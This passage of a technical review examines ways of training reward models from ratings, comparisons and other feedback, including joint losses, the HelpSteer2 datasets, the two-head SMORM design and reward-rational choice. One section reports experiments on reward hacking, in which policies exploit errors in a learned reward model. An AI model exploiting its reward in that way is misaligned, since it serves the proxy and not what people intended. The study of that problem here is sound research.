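$$L = 1 + \tfrac12 \log L_{\text{class}} + \tfrac12 \log L_{\text{reg}}.$$

So if the weights are always at their best values, the reward model is minimising the product of the two losses. Halving either loss halves the product, whatever the size of that loss. The extra 2 in the denominator makes no difference, because Kendall and colleagues' version gives the same result plus a constant.

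Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024) derive the same kind of solution in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, and point out that it in effect weights each loss by its inverse. A developer therefore doesn't have to adjust for one loss being in the hundreds and the other in the hundredths, or for whether the code sums or averages the errors, because the weights cancel these differences in scale.

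### Do the weights measure human uncertainty?

Wu and colleagues interpret the weights as capturing the uncertainty in human decisions. They compare changes in the weights to people shifting their attention between categories and a continuous scale.

There is some basis for linking the weights to uncertainty. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) explains that the method automatically gives less weight to a task with noisy labels, because the noise keeps the loss high. But a loss can be high for many other reasons, such as the scale of the targets. Suppose the classification loss is 0.5 and the regression loss is 2. The weights, $1/(2\lambda^2)$, are then 1 and 0.25. If the developer multiplies all the regression targets by ten, and the returns adjust to match, the regression loss becomes 200 and its weight falls to 0.0025, even though the raters haven't changed.

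Kendall and colleagues say that $\lambda$ depends on the units of the task. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) adds that $\lambda$ reflects the model's capacity and the amount of training data. A small network that can't fit the ratings well would have a larger $\lambda$ than a big one trained on the same ratings.

The weights may not reach the values in the derivation, because they start at values the developer chooses and training adjusts them gradually. In one of Kirchdorfer and colleagues' experiments on images, networks that started with different weights took about 100 of the 400 passes through the data to converge on similar weights. Wu and colleagues don't report what weights their reward models learned or how the weights changed during training, so we can't tell whether the models shifted their emphasis between the two losses, or whether they did so as a person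 would.

### One rating counted twice

The derivation also assumes two separate observations. Kendall and colleagues have a measured distance and an object label for each pixel. They multiply the probabilities of the two, which treats them as independent given the network's predictions. This is a simplification, but the distance and the object label each carry information that the other doesn't.

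Wu and colleagues have only one rating per segment, and that rating determines the target. A rating of 3, for example, always gives a target of 4.33. If the formula is read as a probability model, it counts each rating twice, so 2,000 ratings become 4,000 pieces of evidence.

Counting the ratings twice undermines the idea that $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_r$ measure how much a person relies on categories and how much on distances. It may still do no harm in practice, and a loss can be useful without corresponding to a valid probability model. A single loss, such as the ordered logit loss, can use both the order of the ratings and an underlying quantity while counting each rating once.

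### Results on six control tasks

Wu and colleagues tested the joint method on six simulated control tasks. The simplest was Cartpole-balance, where five numbers describe the state and the policy controls a single force. The most complex was Quadruped, with 78 numbers for the state and 12 for the action. The others were Ball-in-cup, Finger-spin, HalfCheetah and Walker. For each task they tried between two and six rating classes, trained for 4 million steps, and repeated each setting ten times.

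A program supplied 2,000 ratings for each setting by checking which hand-set boundaries a segment's true reward fell between. It gave all the ratings early in training, so the reward model learned mostly from clumsy behaviour and later had to score skilled behaviour.

They compared the joint method with five alternatives:

- proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the true reward
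- the original classifier of White and colleagues
- both losses, with a fixed weight of 0.5 each
- the classification loss alone, with a learned weight
- the regression loss alone, with a learned weight

All the methods that learned a reward also used PPO to train the policy.

According to Wu and colleagues, the joint method consistently beat the original classifier. It also beat the three cut-down versions, except in Cartpole-balance and Walker with two and four classes, where equal weights or regression alone did slightly better. Equal weights generally did better than either loss alone, so much of the benefit may come from using both losses, with the learned weights adding some more. How much the weights add is hard to tell, because the paper shows the scores only in plots with standard errors and reports no significance tests.

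For the version with only the classification loss, the derivation above gives $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\log L_{\text{class}}$, which is lowest exactly where $L_{\text{class}}$ is lowest. The learned weight therefore can't change which reward model is best, only the size of the training steps. If this version differs from the original classifier by more than chance, then the way training proceeds explains some of the differences between methods, and it could also explain part of the joint method's advantage.

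The program that produced the ratings also used only one strategy, adding up the true reward and looking up the class. Joint training still helped, so a similar improvement with human raters would not be evidence that they combine strategies.

### Five chances to beat PPO

Wu and colleagues report that the joint method outperformed PPO trained on the true reward in all six tasks, "given a suitable number of rating classes".

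That condition matters because PPO has one score for each task while the joint method has five, one for each number of classes. If the two methods were equally good, and their scores differed only by independent random variation of the same size, the best of the five would still beat PPO's score five times out of six. It would do so in all six tasks about a third of the time. The actual margins may have been too large to be luck, but counting wins this way can't show that.

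A developer also has no way to pick the suitable number of classes in advance. Wu and colleagues could find it by measuring every policy with the true reward, but people use ratings when they don't have one. A number that works for one task also doesn't carry over to another. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for the original classifier on the same six tasks. Going from three classes to six raised its average score in Walker from 633 to 798 but lowered it in Quadruped from 454 to 200. The standard errors ranged from 4% to 26% of the average, even with ten runs, so a slight advantage in such experiments can easily be due to chance.

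PPO was trained on the true reward, which is also what the policies are scored on. The ratings are only a coarse version of that reward, so they contain no extra information about the goal. A method that learns from ratings could still beat PPO because a learned reward can be easier to learn from, since the gaps between rewards affect how fast a policy improves. Wu and colleagues also list only one set of training settings, which they used for all the methods, and another set might have suited PPO better. If so, their result would show that ratings helped under those settings, but not that they are better than the true reward in general.

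### The baseline has room to improve

Changing the original classifier's settings can also improve its results, without adding a second loss. Rose, White and colleagues (2025) tested different settings in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Replacing the network's activation function raised the score in Cheetah with two classes from 130 to almost 300. They call their results preliminary, and many of the settings had only three to five runs. Still, a gain this large makes it important to tune the baseline before comparing other methods with it.

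Rose and colleagues also tested values of $k$ from 0.1 to 10 in three tasks, each with two and with six classes. A $k$ of 1 gave the best average score in four of the six cases, and they recommend values near 1. In Walker with two classes, the average score was 923 with a $k$ of 1 and 839 with a $k$ of 10. Wu and colleagues used a $k$ of 30, which is above this range.

This could explain some of what the regression loss contributes. With four equal classes and a $k$ of 30, the classification loss has a large gradient for a top-class segment whose return is 0.1. The gradient is more than 100 times smaller once the return reaches 1, so the segment has almost no further effect on training. With a $k$ of 1, the gradient shrinks by only about 30%. The regression loss keeps moving a return towards its target even after the segment is classified correctly, so it might compensate for a $k$ that is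 too high. Repeating the comparison with a $k$ of 1 would test this, and replacing the logarithmic targets with evenly spaced ones would show how much the results depend on the logarithmic formula.

*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* improves on the baseline by using the ratings in a second way. It keeps the original classifier as its reward model but also pushes the policy away from behaviour with low ratings, most strongly from the lowest class. This raised the average score in 22 of 24 settings. The largest improvement, 226% in Quadruped with five classes, is doubtful because the table gives the same score and standard error, 742.05 ± 50.99, for Walker with four classes. One of the two entries is probably a copying error.

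### What happened with ratings from people

Wu and colleagues presented the joint method as a poster at a workshop on models of human feedback at a 2025 machine learning conference. They planned to try it with people giving ratings during training, and on robots such as drones, but no later version seems to have appeared. Other researchers have continued to build on the original classifier. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), for instance, keeps the classifier's basic design but gets the ratings from AI models that can interpret images.

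*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* comes closest to testing the joint method's premise, though its method, R4, takes nearly the opposite approach. Wu and colleagues add a fixed number for each class, whereas R4 uses only the order of the classes. It picks one segment from each class, ranks them by predicted return, and takes the squared difference between each segment's rank and its class. If three segments have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but their predicted returns put them at ranks 0, 2 and 1, the average squared error is about 0.67. If the order is right, the loss is zero however far apart the returns are, so segments in the same class can keep different returns. In practice, R4 uses a smooth approximation to the ranks, because ordinary ranks change in jumps and provide no useful gradient for training the network.

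Eight people rated clips of two simulated robots. Each person chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. The researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings per person and task, then used those models to train policies. The table shows the policies' average final scores, measured by the true reward.

| Task | Original classifier | R4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher: move an arm to a target | −44.6 | −27.7 |
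| Hopper: hop forward on one leg | 724 | 1,410 |

Both differences were statistically significant. Some of R4's lead may come from the number of classes, since White and colleagues had found that their classifier does worse when there are too many. Some participants also put just one clip in a class, which makes its boundaries hard to place. Even so, R4 clearly beat the classifier on human ratings with one loss and no numerical targets, so the classifier's weaknesses don't show that a reward model needs a second task.

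The study didn't include the joint method, so it doesn't show which of the two approaches is better. Its ratings are public and, unlike the synthetic ones, often differ between clips with nearly the same true reward. A program with fixed boundaries would rate such clips differently only if they fell on either side of a boundary.

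## Do comparisons and scores make a better reward model together?

Wu and colleagues had only one rating for each segment, so their second loss couldn't add any information about the rater. Developers of language models can instead ask people to score two answers and also say which is better, then train one network on both kinds of label. To judge whether this helps, researchers need to know how well each kind works alone. That is hard to find out because rating and comparison datasets usually contain different answers, judged by different people.

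### The same answers, rated and compared

NVIDIA collected both comparisons and scores for the same answers. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the scores. About 1,000 annotators in the US scored each answer in a pair from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people scored every answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people scored the answer, and the researchers kept the three annotations that agreed best. The researchers and their contractor discarded about half of all the annotations, leaving a final dataset that covers 10,681 prompts.

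After scoring the two answers, the annotators also chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. NVIDIA later published these choices as *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The strength of preference correlated closely (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness scores. Bansal and colleagues had found far more conflict between ratings and comparisons, but they collected the two from different people, while NVIDIA's annotators compared answers they had just scored. The comparisons still added information, because the annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

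The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model is right when it gives the better answer the higher reward. The overall score is the average accuracy across four categories (chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning), and guessing would score 50.

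They tried three comparison losses. Write $\Delta$ for the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the other, and $m$ for the strength of the preference, from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The plain loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ and ignores $m$. The other two use it in different places:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad L_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(\Delta).$$

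The margin loss trains the reward model to put a bigger gap between two answers' scores when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss instead counts a pair with a strong preference up to three times. Suppose the annotators found one answer much better, and the reward model puts it ahead by only 1 point. The margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94, so the margin loss penalises the model heavily even though it has the order right. If the model puts the better answer 3 points behind, the scaled loss is larger, at 9.15 compared with 6.00 for the margin loss.

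| Training | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Plain comparison loss | 91.5 |
| Margin comparison loss | 91.5 |
| Scaled comparison loss | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled comparison loss | 93.7 |
| Scaled comparison loss, then regression on helpfulness | 92.2 |

Regression did a little better than the plain comparison loss and about as well as the scaled one. The researchers concluded that the format matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the labels. That seems fair, though emphasising strong preferences may also help by giving more weight to the more reliable labels. The researchers expect annotators to make more mistakes when the difference is slight.

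The model that predicted scores for five attributes did slightly worse on RewardBench than the one that predicted only helpfulness, even though the researchers had tuned the weights of the five scores on that benchmark.

### A second loss or a second set of labels?

The best result came from training in two stages, first with regression on the ratings and then with the scaled loss on the comparisons. The network never trains on both losses at once, so this isn't joint training in the sense of Wu and colleagues.

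The order of the stages mattered. Training on comparisons first and regression second gave 92.2, below regression alone. The researchers suspect that the two stages use mismatched reward scales. A comparison loss does not fix the level of the rewards, and rewards from their best model ran from about −33 to 3. A regression loss with targets between 0 and 4 then starts with very large errors, and correcting them may damage what the network has learned.

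To separate the effect of a second loss from the effect of new labels, one check used comparisons derived from the original ratings in the second stage, with the answer rated more helpful as the winner. This scored 92.9, compared with 93.0 for regression alone and 93.7 with the comparisons annotators had made. This suggests that the gain came from the new labels, since adding a second loss based on the original ratings did not raise the score.

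The differences are small, however. With 2,985 prompts and an accuracy of 93%, the sampling error is about half a point per model. All the models were tested on the same prompts, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable, but the researchers report only a single score for each method. They also evaluated several saved versions of each model on RewardBench and reported the best. Pushing the network's parameters past their final values, in the direction training had moved them, then raised the score from 93.7 to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

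It is less clear that the combination produces better policies. The researchers trained policies with their best reward model and tested them on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts on which a GPT-4 model judges the answers. The starting model scored 55.7. Training with PPO raised this to 58.6, and training with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, raised it to 85.0, so the choice of algorithm made a 26-point difference with the same reward model. An older reward model trained only by regression gave 49.3 with PPO, but it also started from a weaker network, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the second kind of label.

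### Why regression won by more in smaller networks

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, used the same two NVIDIA datasets and got a much more one-sided result. They trained reward models from 40 language models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, once by regression on the ratings and once with the plain comparison loss. Regression did better on RewardBench for 37 of the 40, and by 13 points on average.

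Part of the explanation is the information each loss used. The plain loss ignores how strong a preference is. There are also fewer comparisons, because NVIDIA removed the 22% of pairs whose judgements averaged roughly zero. The annotators had no option to call a tie, and in a typical removed pair, two people slightly preferred one answer and a third slightly preferred the other. Ahrabian and colleagues nevertheless describe these as pairs that the annotators couldn't tell apart.

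When a tied pair is removed, a comparison model learns nothing from those two answers. A regression model can still learn from them because their ratings stay in its dataset. It can learn what good answers look like from two that both score 4, and what bad ones look like from two that both score 1. The regression models also went through their data twice, and the comparison models once. With batches of 64, that meant roughly 630 updates for the regression models and 106 for the comparison models.

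All of this was mostly true of NVIDIA's experiment too, where the plain comparison loss trailed by only 1.5 points. The obvious remaining difference is the network. A 70-billion-parameter model may already represent the quality of an answer so well that a few thousand comparisons are enough to extract it. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest something similar and say that the gap is much smaller for their stronger models, but their tables don't clearly support this. Gemma-2-9b, one of the two stronger models they name, has a gap of 15.8 points, and Falcon3-10B, the largest model in the tables, has the largest gap, 28.2 points.

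A shortage of comparisons would explain the result better. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for two of the same networks trained on much larger sets of comparisons. The RewardBench scores from both papers are below.

| Labels | Gemma 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 6,766 comparisons | 61.8 | 57.8 |
| 40,000 comparisons | 64.2 | 68.5 |
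| 400,000 comparisons | 68.2 | 76.3 |
| About 20,000 rated answers | 64.6 | 77.6 |

The larger sets come from a different source, Unified-Feedback, and the two groups used different training settings, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that a small network needs many more comparisons than ratings to reach the same accuracy. Ahrabian and colleagues also saw more overfitting and instability with comparisons, as one would expect with too little data.

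So regression seems the better choice for a developer with a small network and a few thousand carefully judged answers. But careful ratings are expensive and comparisons are easier to collect in bulk, which is a practical reason to train on both.

### Two heads on one network

Zhang and colleagues' design, SMORM, trains on comparisons and scores at the same time. Like an ordinary reward model, it starts from a language model with the word-prediction layer removed. The remaining network turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a long list of numbers, $f(x,y)$, that encodes information about the answer. Two new layers, called heads, take this list as input. The comparison head outputs a single reward, $w^\top f(x,y)$. The attribute head outputs a list of scores, $V^\top f(x,y)$, with one score for each attribute, such as the five in HelpSteer2.

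The comparison head trains on pairs with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and the attribute head on answers $y'$ for which annotators gave a list of scores $s$. The full loss is the sum of the two:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(w^\top f(x,y_w) - w^\top f(x,y_l)\big) + \big\lVert V^\top f(x',y') - s \big\rVert^2.$$

Each head has its own parameters, but both losses also adjust the shared network, so ratings can improve the comparison head and comparisons can improve the attribute head. The comparisons and ratings don't have to come from the same prompts, so a developer can combine a big set of comparisons with a small set of ratings.

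Unlike Wu and colleagues, who learned the weights of their losses, Zhang and colleagues gave both losses a weight of 1. They varied the weight of the attribute loss between 0.01 and 10 and found the results fairly stable. At 0.01 the attribute head did slightly worse than a model trained on ratings alone, and at 10 the comparison head did slightly worse than a model trained on comparisons alone.

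After training, the developer can take the reward from the comparison head, the average of the attribute scores, or the average of both heads. Each option takes only one pass through the network, whereas two separate reward models would take two.

### What the theorems assume

Zhang and colleagues offer two theorems to explain why the heads help each other. The first connects the comparison head's reward, $r_s$, with the average attribute score, $r_m$. For every answer,

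$$r_m(x,y) \ge c\, r_s(x,y) - \varepsilon,$$

where $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. They take this to mean that, once both heads are trained, a high reward from the comparison head guarantees a decent attribute score. A policy could then learn from that head's reward alone and still improve in the finer qualities. Without a trained attribute head, $c$ is zero and the guarantee disappears.

The key assumption is that answers people prefer also tend to have higher total attribute scores. This looks safe for HelpSteer2, where helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, and small but positive correlations with complexity and verbosity. It could fail elsewhere, for example if annotators preferred answers that refuse dangerous requests while the attribute scores rewarded detail and completeness. The two heads would then push the network's weights in different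 directions.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee may be weak. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 2, and the comparison head gives answer A a reward of 4 and answer B a reward of 2. The theorem then guarantees only that A's attribute score is at least 0 and B's is at least −1. A could score 1 and B could score 3, so the heads can disagree about which answer is better without contradicting the theorem. The proof also treats the shared network's outputs as fixed. It would apply equally to two heads added one after the other to a finished network, so it can't explain a benefit from training them together.

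According to the second theorem, training the two heads jointly reduces the expected error of each head's rewards. The argument is that every additional label carries some information about the shared network's parameters, so they can be estimated more precisely. This relies on a single set of parameters being right for both kinds of label, on normally distributed noise, and on enough data for the estimates to settle. If the network is too small to fit both kinds of label at once, the first condition fails, and adding a task could make either head worse.

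The theorem is perhaps best read as a formal version of the idea that related data helps. It contains no assumption about how people compare or score.

### Large gains over weak baselines

Joint training improved both heads in every experiment. The table shows RewardBench scores. The ratings came from UltraFeedback in the experiments with 400,000 comparisons and from HelpSteer2 in those with 40,000.

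| Network and number of comparisons | Comparisons only | Joint, comparison head | Ratings only | Joint, attribute head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The comparison head gained between 3.5 and 9.3 points. But Zhang and colleagues took the scores for comparisons alone from an earlier paper, and the joint models learned from more labels. A fairer test would have given the comparison-only model the same extra answers, with their ratings turned into comparisons.

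They also list a rival method, GRM, which uses no ratings. It trains the network to keep writing text well while it learns to compare, so that it doesn't lose its general abilities. The best version of GRM came within 0.3 to 1.5 points of the joint model in all four rows. Much of the ratings' benefit to the comparison head may therefore be that they stop the network from fitting the comparisons too narrowly, as any sensible second task might. Zhang and colleagues did find GRM much more sensitive to the weight of its second task.

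The attribute head's gains are larger, at 4.4 to 13.9 points, but they are measured against low baselines. Zhang and colleagues' ratings-only models scored 55.8 with Gemma and 66.0 with Mistral. Ahrabian and colleagues trained the same two networks on the same HelpSteer2 ratings, also without joint training, and scored 64.6 and 77.6. Against these higher scores, the gain from joint training shrinks from 9.6 points to 0.8 with Gemma and from 13.9 to 2.3 with Mistral.

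How the five scores are combined into one reward probably explains some of this. Ahrabian and colleagues chose a weight for each attribute using a small set of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues average their own model's attribute scores, and presumably did the same for the baseline. A plain average rewards verbosity as much as correctness, although verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness in the ratings.

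Their results on RM-Bench fit this explanation. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can detect small errors regardless of style. In its hard items, the right answer is short and the wrong one detailed. Joint training raised the attribute head's score by between 2.3 and 12.4 points, to at most 64.4. Zhang and colleagues also examined the items in which both answers have the same style, so complexity and verbosity should make no difference. In the model trained on ratings alone, the difference between the two answers' complexity scores had a variance of 1.29 across items. Joint training reduced this variance to 0.11 and raised the average difference in helpfulness scores between right and wrong answers from 0.08 to 0.43. Training on comparisons apparently made the attribute head less sensitive to style, though well-chosen weights might have achieved part of this too.

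In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues turned HelpSteer2's ratings into comparisons and trained both heads on this data, so the second loss required no new labels. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the attribute head's score rose from 51.3 to 56.8. This is weak evidence against NVIDIA's finding that converted ratings add nothing, because 51.3 is barely better than guessing, and Ahrabian and colleagues reached 77.7 with the same network and ratings. A second loss may well help when training is going badly, but this experiment gives little evidence about whether it helps when training is going well.

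### Does a 7B model beat a 70B one?

A 7-billion-parameter SMORM model scored 89.0, and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings scored 88.8. Zhang and colleagues claim that the smaller model outperforms the larger one, but the difference is well within sampling error.

The smaller model's 89.0 also depended on a gating network, a small network that sets how much each attribute counts, which the researchers trained on the 40,000 comparisons. With a plain average of the attributes, the same design had scored 79.9, so the gating network contributed about nine points. The table has no model with gating but without joint training to compare it with. The 70B model learned only from the ratings and started from the original Llama 3. When NVIDIA repeated the regression with the newer Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the resulting model scored 92.4.

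The same table wrongly gives NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter model an average of 93.7. Wang and colleagues report 92.0 overall and 93.7 for reasoning. Zhang and colleagues copied the five scores correctly but put the overall score under "Chat" and shifted the others one column to the right. The mistake makes the largest model look better than it was, so it doesn't favour their own model.

GPT models, rather than people, produced UltraFeedback's 240,000 sets of ratings. Some of the comparisons in Skywork80K, which Zhang and colleagues used for their 8-billion-parameter model, also come from a dataset with GPT-4's judgements. This can affect scores on RewardBench, because GPT-4 supplied some of the benchmark's correct answers in the difficult chat category. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares NVIDIA's best model with one trained on the Skywork data. The two were within about two points of each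 other on the items people had labelled, but the Skywork model was 11 to 19 points ahead on those GPT-4 had labelled.

### Does it prevent reward hacking?

To test for reward hacking, Zhang and colleagues used each reward model to guide a small policy, then scored the policy's answers with a second, larger reward model that they treated as the truth. If the first model's reward keeps rising while the second's falls, the policy is exploiting errors in the first model. They used both PPO and best-of-N sampling, with N up to 405.

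The results depended on the prompts and the network:

- When the prompts came from the same source as the comparisons, a PPO policy trained on the plain comparison model improved at first and then got worse. GRM's policy improved faster but also declined. With SMORM's comparison head, the policy kept improving.
- When the prompts came from a different source and the reward models used Gemma 2B, GRM held up in PPO but not in best-of-N sampling. SMORM held up in both.
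- With the larger Mistral 7B and prompts from a different source, none of the methods showed clear reward hacking, but SMORM led by more.

As an alternative to joint training, Zhang and colleagues also trained a comparison model and an attribute model separately and combined their scores. With Gemma 2B and prompts from a different source, this pair did better than GRM in both tests. In best-of-N sampling, however, it did worse than the comparison model alone, because the attribute model was weak. SMORM did better than all of them, even when only its comparison head supplied the reward. Its advantage therefore came from the ratings' effect on the shared network, and adding an attribute score to the reward was not enough.

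This is better evidence for joint training than the benchmark scores are, but the judge was also a reward model, trained on Unified-Feedback, the same collection that supplied the prompts and, in some tests, the comparisons. A policy that exploited a weakness shared by both reward models would look as if it had improved. The researchers also list a weight of zero for the penalty that normally keeps a policy close to its starting point. That makes reward hacking more likely, so a developer who uses the penalty might see a smaller benefit from joint training.

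No people judged the finished policies, but as a second check GPT-4o compared their answers to 500 prompts. It preferred the SMORM policy's answers to those of the policy trained on comparisons alone in 71% to 76% of cases, and to those of the GRM policy in 66% to 70%.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how training changed the policies' answers. Under the plain comparison model, answers became more complex and verbose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. Under SMORM, all five attributes rose. The pattern is plausible and matches the common complaint that reward models favour long answers. But SMORM's own attribute head produced these measurements, so they are not fully independent evidence of its benefits.

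### Other ways to divide the work

ArmoRM is the source of the gating idea. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes how it predicts a set of attribute scores $r_k$ and combines them with weights $g_k$ that depend on the prompt:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, r_k(x,y).$$

The gating network can then give more weight to correctness for a medical question and to style for a poem request. The attribute scores come from regression on ratings, while the gating network learns from comparisons, so the two kinds of label are used at different stages, as in NVIDIA's method. According to Zhang and colleagues, ArmoRM used 585,400 rated examples and about a million comparisons. Zhang and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model matched ArmoRM's RewardBench score of 90.4 with 20,000 ratings and 80,000 comparisons,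 although it started from a newer version of Llama.

*Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) divides the labels by type of prompt instead. Its reward model learns from comparisons on ordinary chat prompts and from right-or-wrong labels on reasoning problems. One network handles both tasks, but each prompt involves only one of them.

*RM-R1* (2025) changes the procedure as well as the label. Its generative reward model first sorts the prompt into chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a rubric and judges both answers against it. For reasoning, it solves the problem and checks the answers against its solution.

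Of these designs, RM-R1 looks most like a judge with several strategies, because it follows different procedures for different prompts. But its developers chose procedures they thought would work, rather than fitting them to records of how people judge. ArmoRM's changing weights resemble the view that people adjust one process to suit the situation, but the weights depend only on the prompt. If a rater prefers answer A when hurried and answer B when not, ArmoRM would still give each answer the same reward in both cases. SMORM has two heads because its data has two formats, and neither head represents a way of deciding.

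The guidelines for NVIDIA's data give some evidence of how annotators chose between answers. They told annotators to consider four criteria in order: following the instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. Earlier criteria were to count for more when criteria conflicted, and the shorter answer was to win if two were otherwise tied. This is close to the take-the-best strategy, and a single reward with suitable weights can reproduce it. If an annotator followed the guidelines faithfully, a reward model would not need to represent more than one strategy.

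The annotators also explained each choice in writing, and the researchers trained a model to read two answers side by side, write a similar justification, and then name the better answer. Learning to write justifications made the model worse at choosing the better answer. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for the same kind of model trained to choose without a justification. The task may have been too hard to learn from fewer than 7,000 pairs.

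## Can different kinds of feedback be read as evidence of one reward?

SMORM uses one head for comparisons and another for scores, so the model has a separate reward for each. Another approach assumes that the person has a single hidden reward and treats each of their actions as a noisy sign of it, whether they pick a segment, give a score of 4, push a robot's arm aside or press stop. The developer specifies how probable each action would be under any given reward, then looks for the reward that best explains all the actions together.

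### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many feedback types fit one formula. The person chooses an option $c$ from a set of options $\mathcal{C}$, and each option stands for some behaviour, $\psi(c)$. The probability of the choice is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}.$$

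When the person chooses between two segments, this is the Bradley–Terry model. For other types of feedback, the developer has to work out what else the person could have done and what behaviour each option represents.

| Feedback type | Options | Behaviour the option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two segments shown | The segment itself |
| Demonstration | Every way of doing the task | The way the person did it |
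| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Stop | Press the button, or do nothing | Standing still from then on, or carrying on as planned |

Researchers often guess which options a person was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to inferring the wrong reward. For example, if nobody presses stop, the formula counts this as approval, but the person may have left the room.

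The formula is also hard to compute for demonstrations, because it needs a sum over every possible run. A task with five possible moves at each of ten steps has almost 10 million runs. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) raises this objection and treats feedback as orderings instead. Another solution is to treat each step as a separate choice between five moves, and to value each move by the total reward that can follow it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still applies Jeon and colleagues' formula to all four feedback types in the table.

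### A comparison and a stop together

Suppose a robot is carrying a tray, and three explanations of what its owner wants are equally likely. The owner may want the tray in the next room but the robot off the rug (the room is worth 2 and the rug is worth −4). The owner may want the robot to keep out of that room (the room is worth −2 and the rug is worth 0). Or the owner may want the tray delivered by any route (the room is worth 2 and the rug is worth 0). Standing still is worth 0, and $\beta$ is 1.

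The owner watches two clips, one where the robot crosses bare tiles to reach the room and one where it stays put, and prefers the first. Later, the robot heads across the rug toward the room, and the owner presses stop. The table shows the probability of each explanation, rounded to whole percentages.

| What the owner wants | After the comparison alone | After the stop alone | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
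| Deliver, but keep off the rug | 47% | 47% | 79% |
| Keep out of the room | 6% | 47% | 11% |
| Deliver by any route | 47% | 6% | 11% |

The comparison shows that the owner wants the tray delivered but provides no information about the rug. The stop shows that something about the robot's plan was bad, which could be the rug or the room. Only the first explanation makes both actions likely, giving them a joint probability of 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.78. The other two each give 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.10.

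The robot would have learned as much from a second comparison, between crossing the rug and staying put, as it did from the stop. But the owner pressed stop to protect the rug, so the robot got this information without asking for it.

To combine $n$ pieces of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply their probabilities:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid r).$$

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so this method also adds up losses, but the probability models determine the weight of each loss, mainly through $\beta$. When two segments have equal rewards, the gradient pushing those rewards apart is five times as large for a comparison with a $\beta$ of 5 as for one with a $\beta$ of 1. Comparisons alone can't determine $\beta$, but with two feedback types a developer can in principle estimate the ratio of their $\beta$s, because both types have to fit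 the same rewards.

### A rating as a position between thresholds

Ratings need a different formula, and the ordered logit supplies one. It assumes that the person senses the reward $R(x)$ plus some logistic noise, and reports which class the result falls into. With five classes and thresholds $\theta_1 < \theta_2 < \theta_3 < \theta_4$, the probability of a rating of $k$ is

$$P(y = k \mid x) = \sigma\big(\theta_k - R(x)\big) - \sigma\big(\theta_{k-1} - R(x)\big),$$

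where $\theta_0$ is minus infinity and $\theta_5$ is plus infinity. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced. Suppose they are −2, 0, 0.5 and 3, and a segment has a reward of 1.

| Rating | Range of sensed reward | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below −2 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −2 to 0 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 0 to 0.5 | 10.9% |
| 4 | 0.5 to 3 | 50.3% |
| 5 | Above 3 | 11.9% |

At a reward of 1, this person is twice as likely to give a 2 as a 3, even though the reward is closer to the range for a 3, because they hardly ever use 3.

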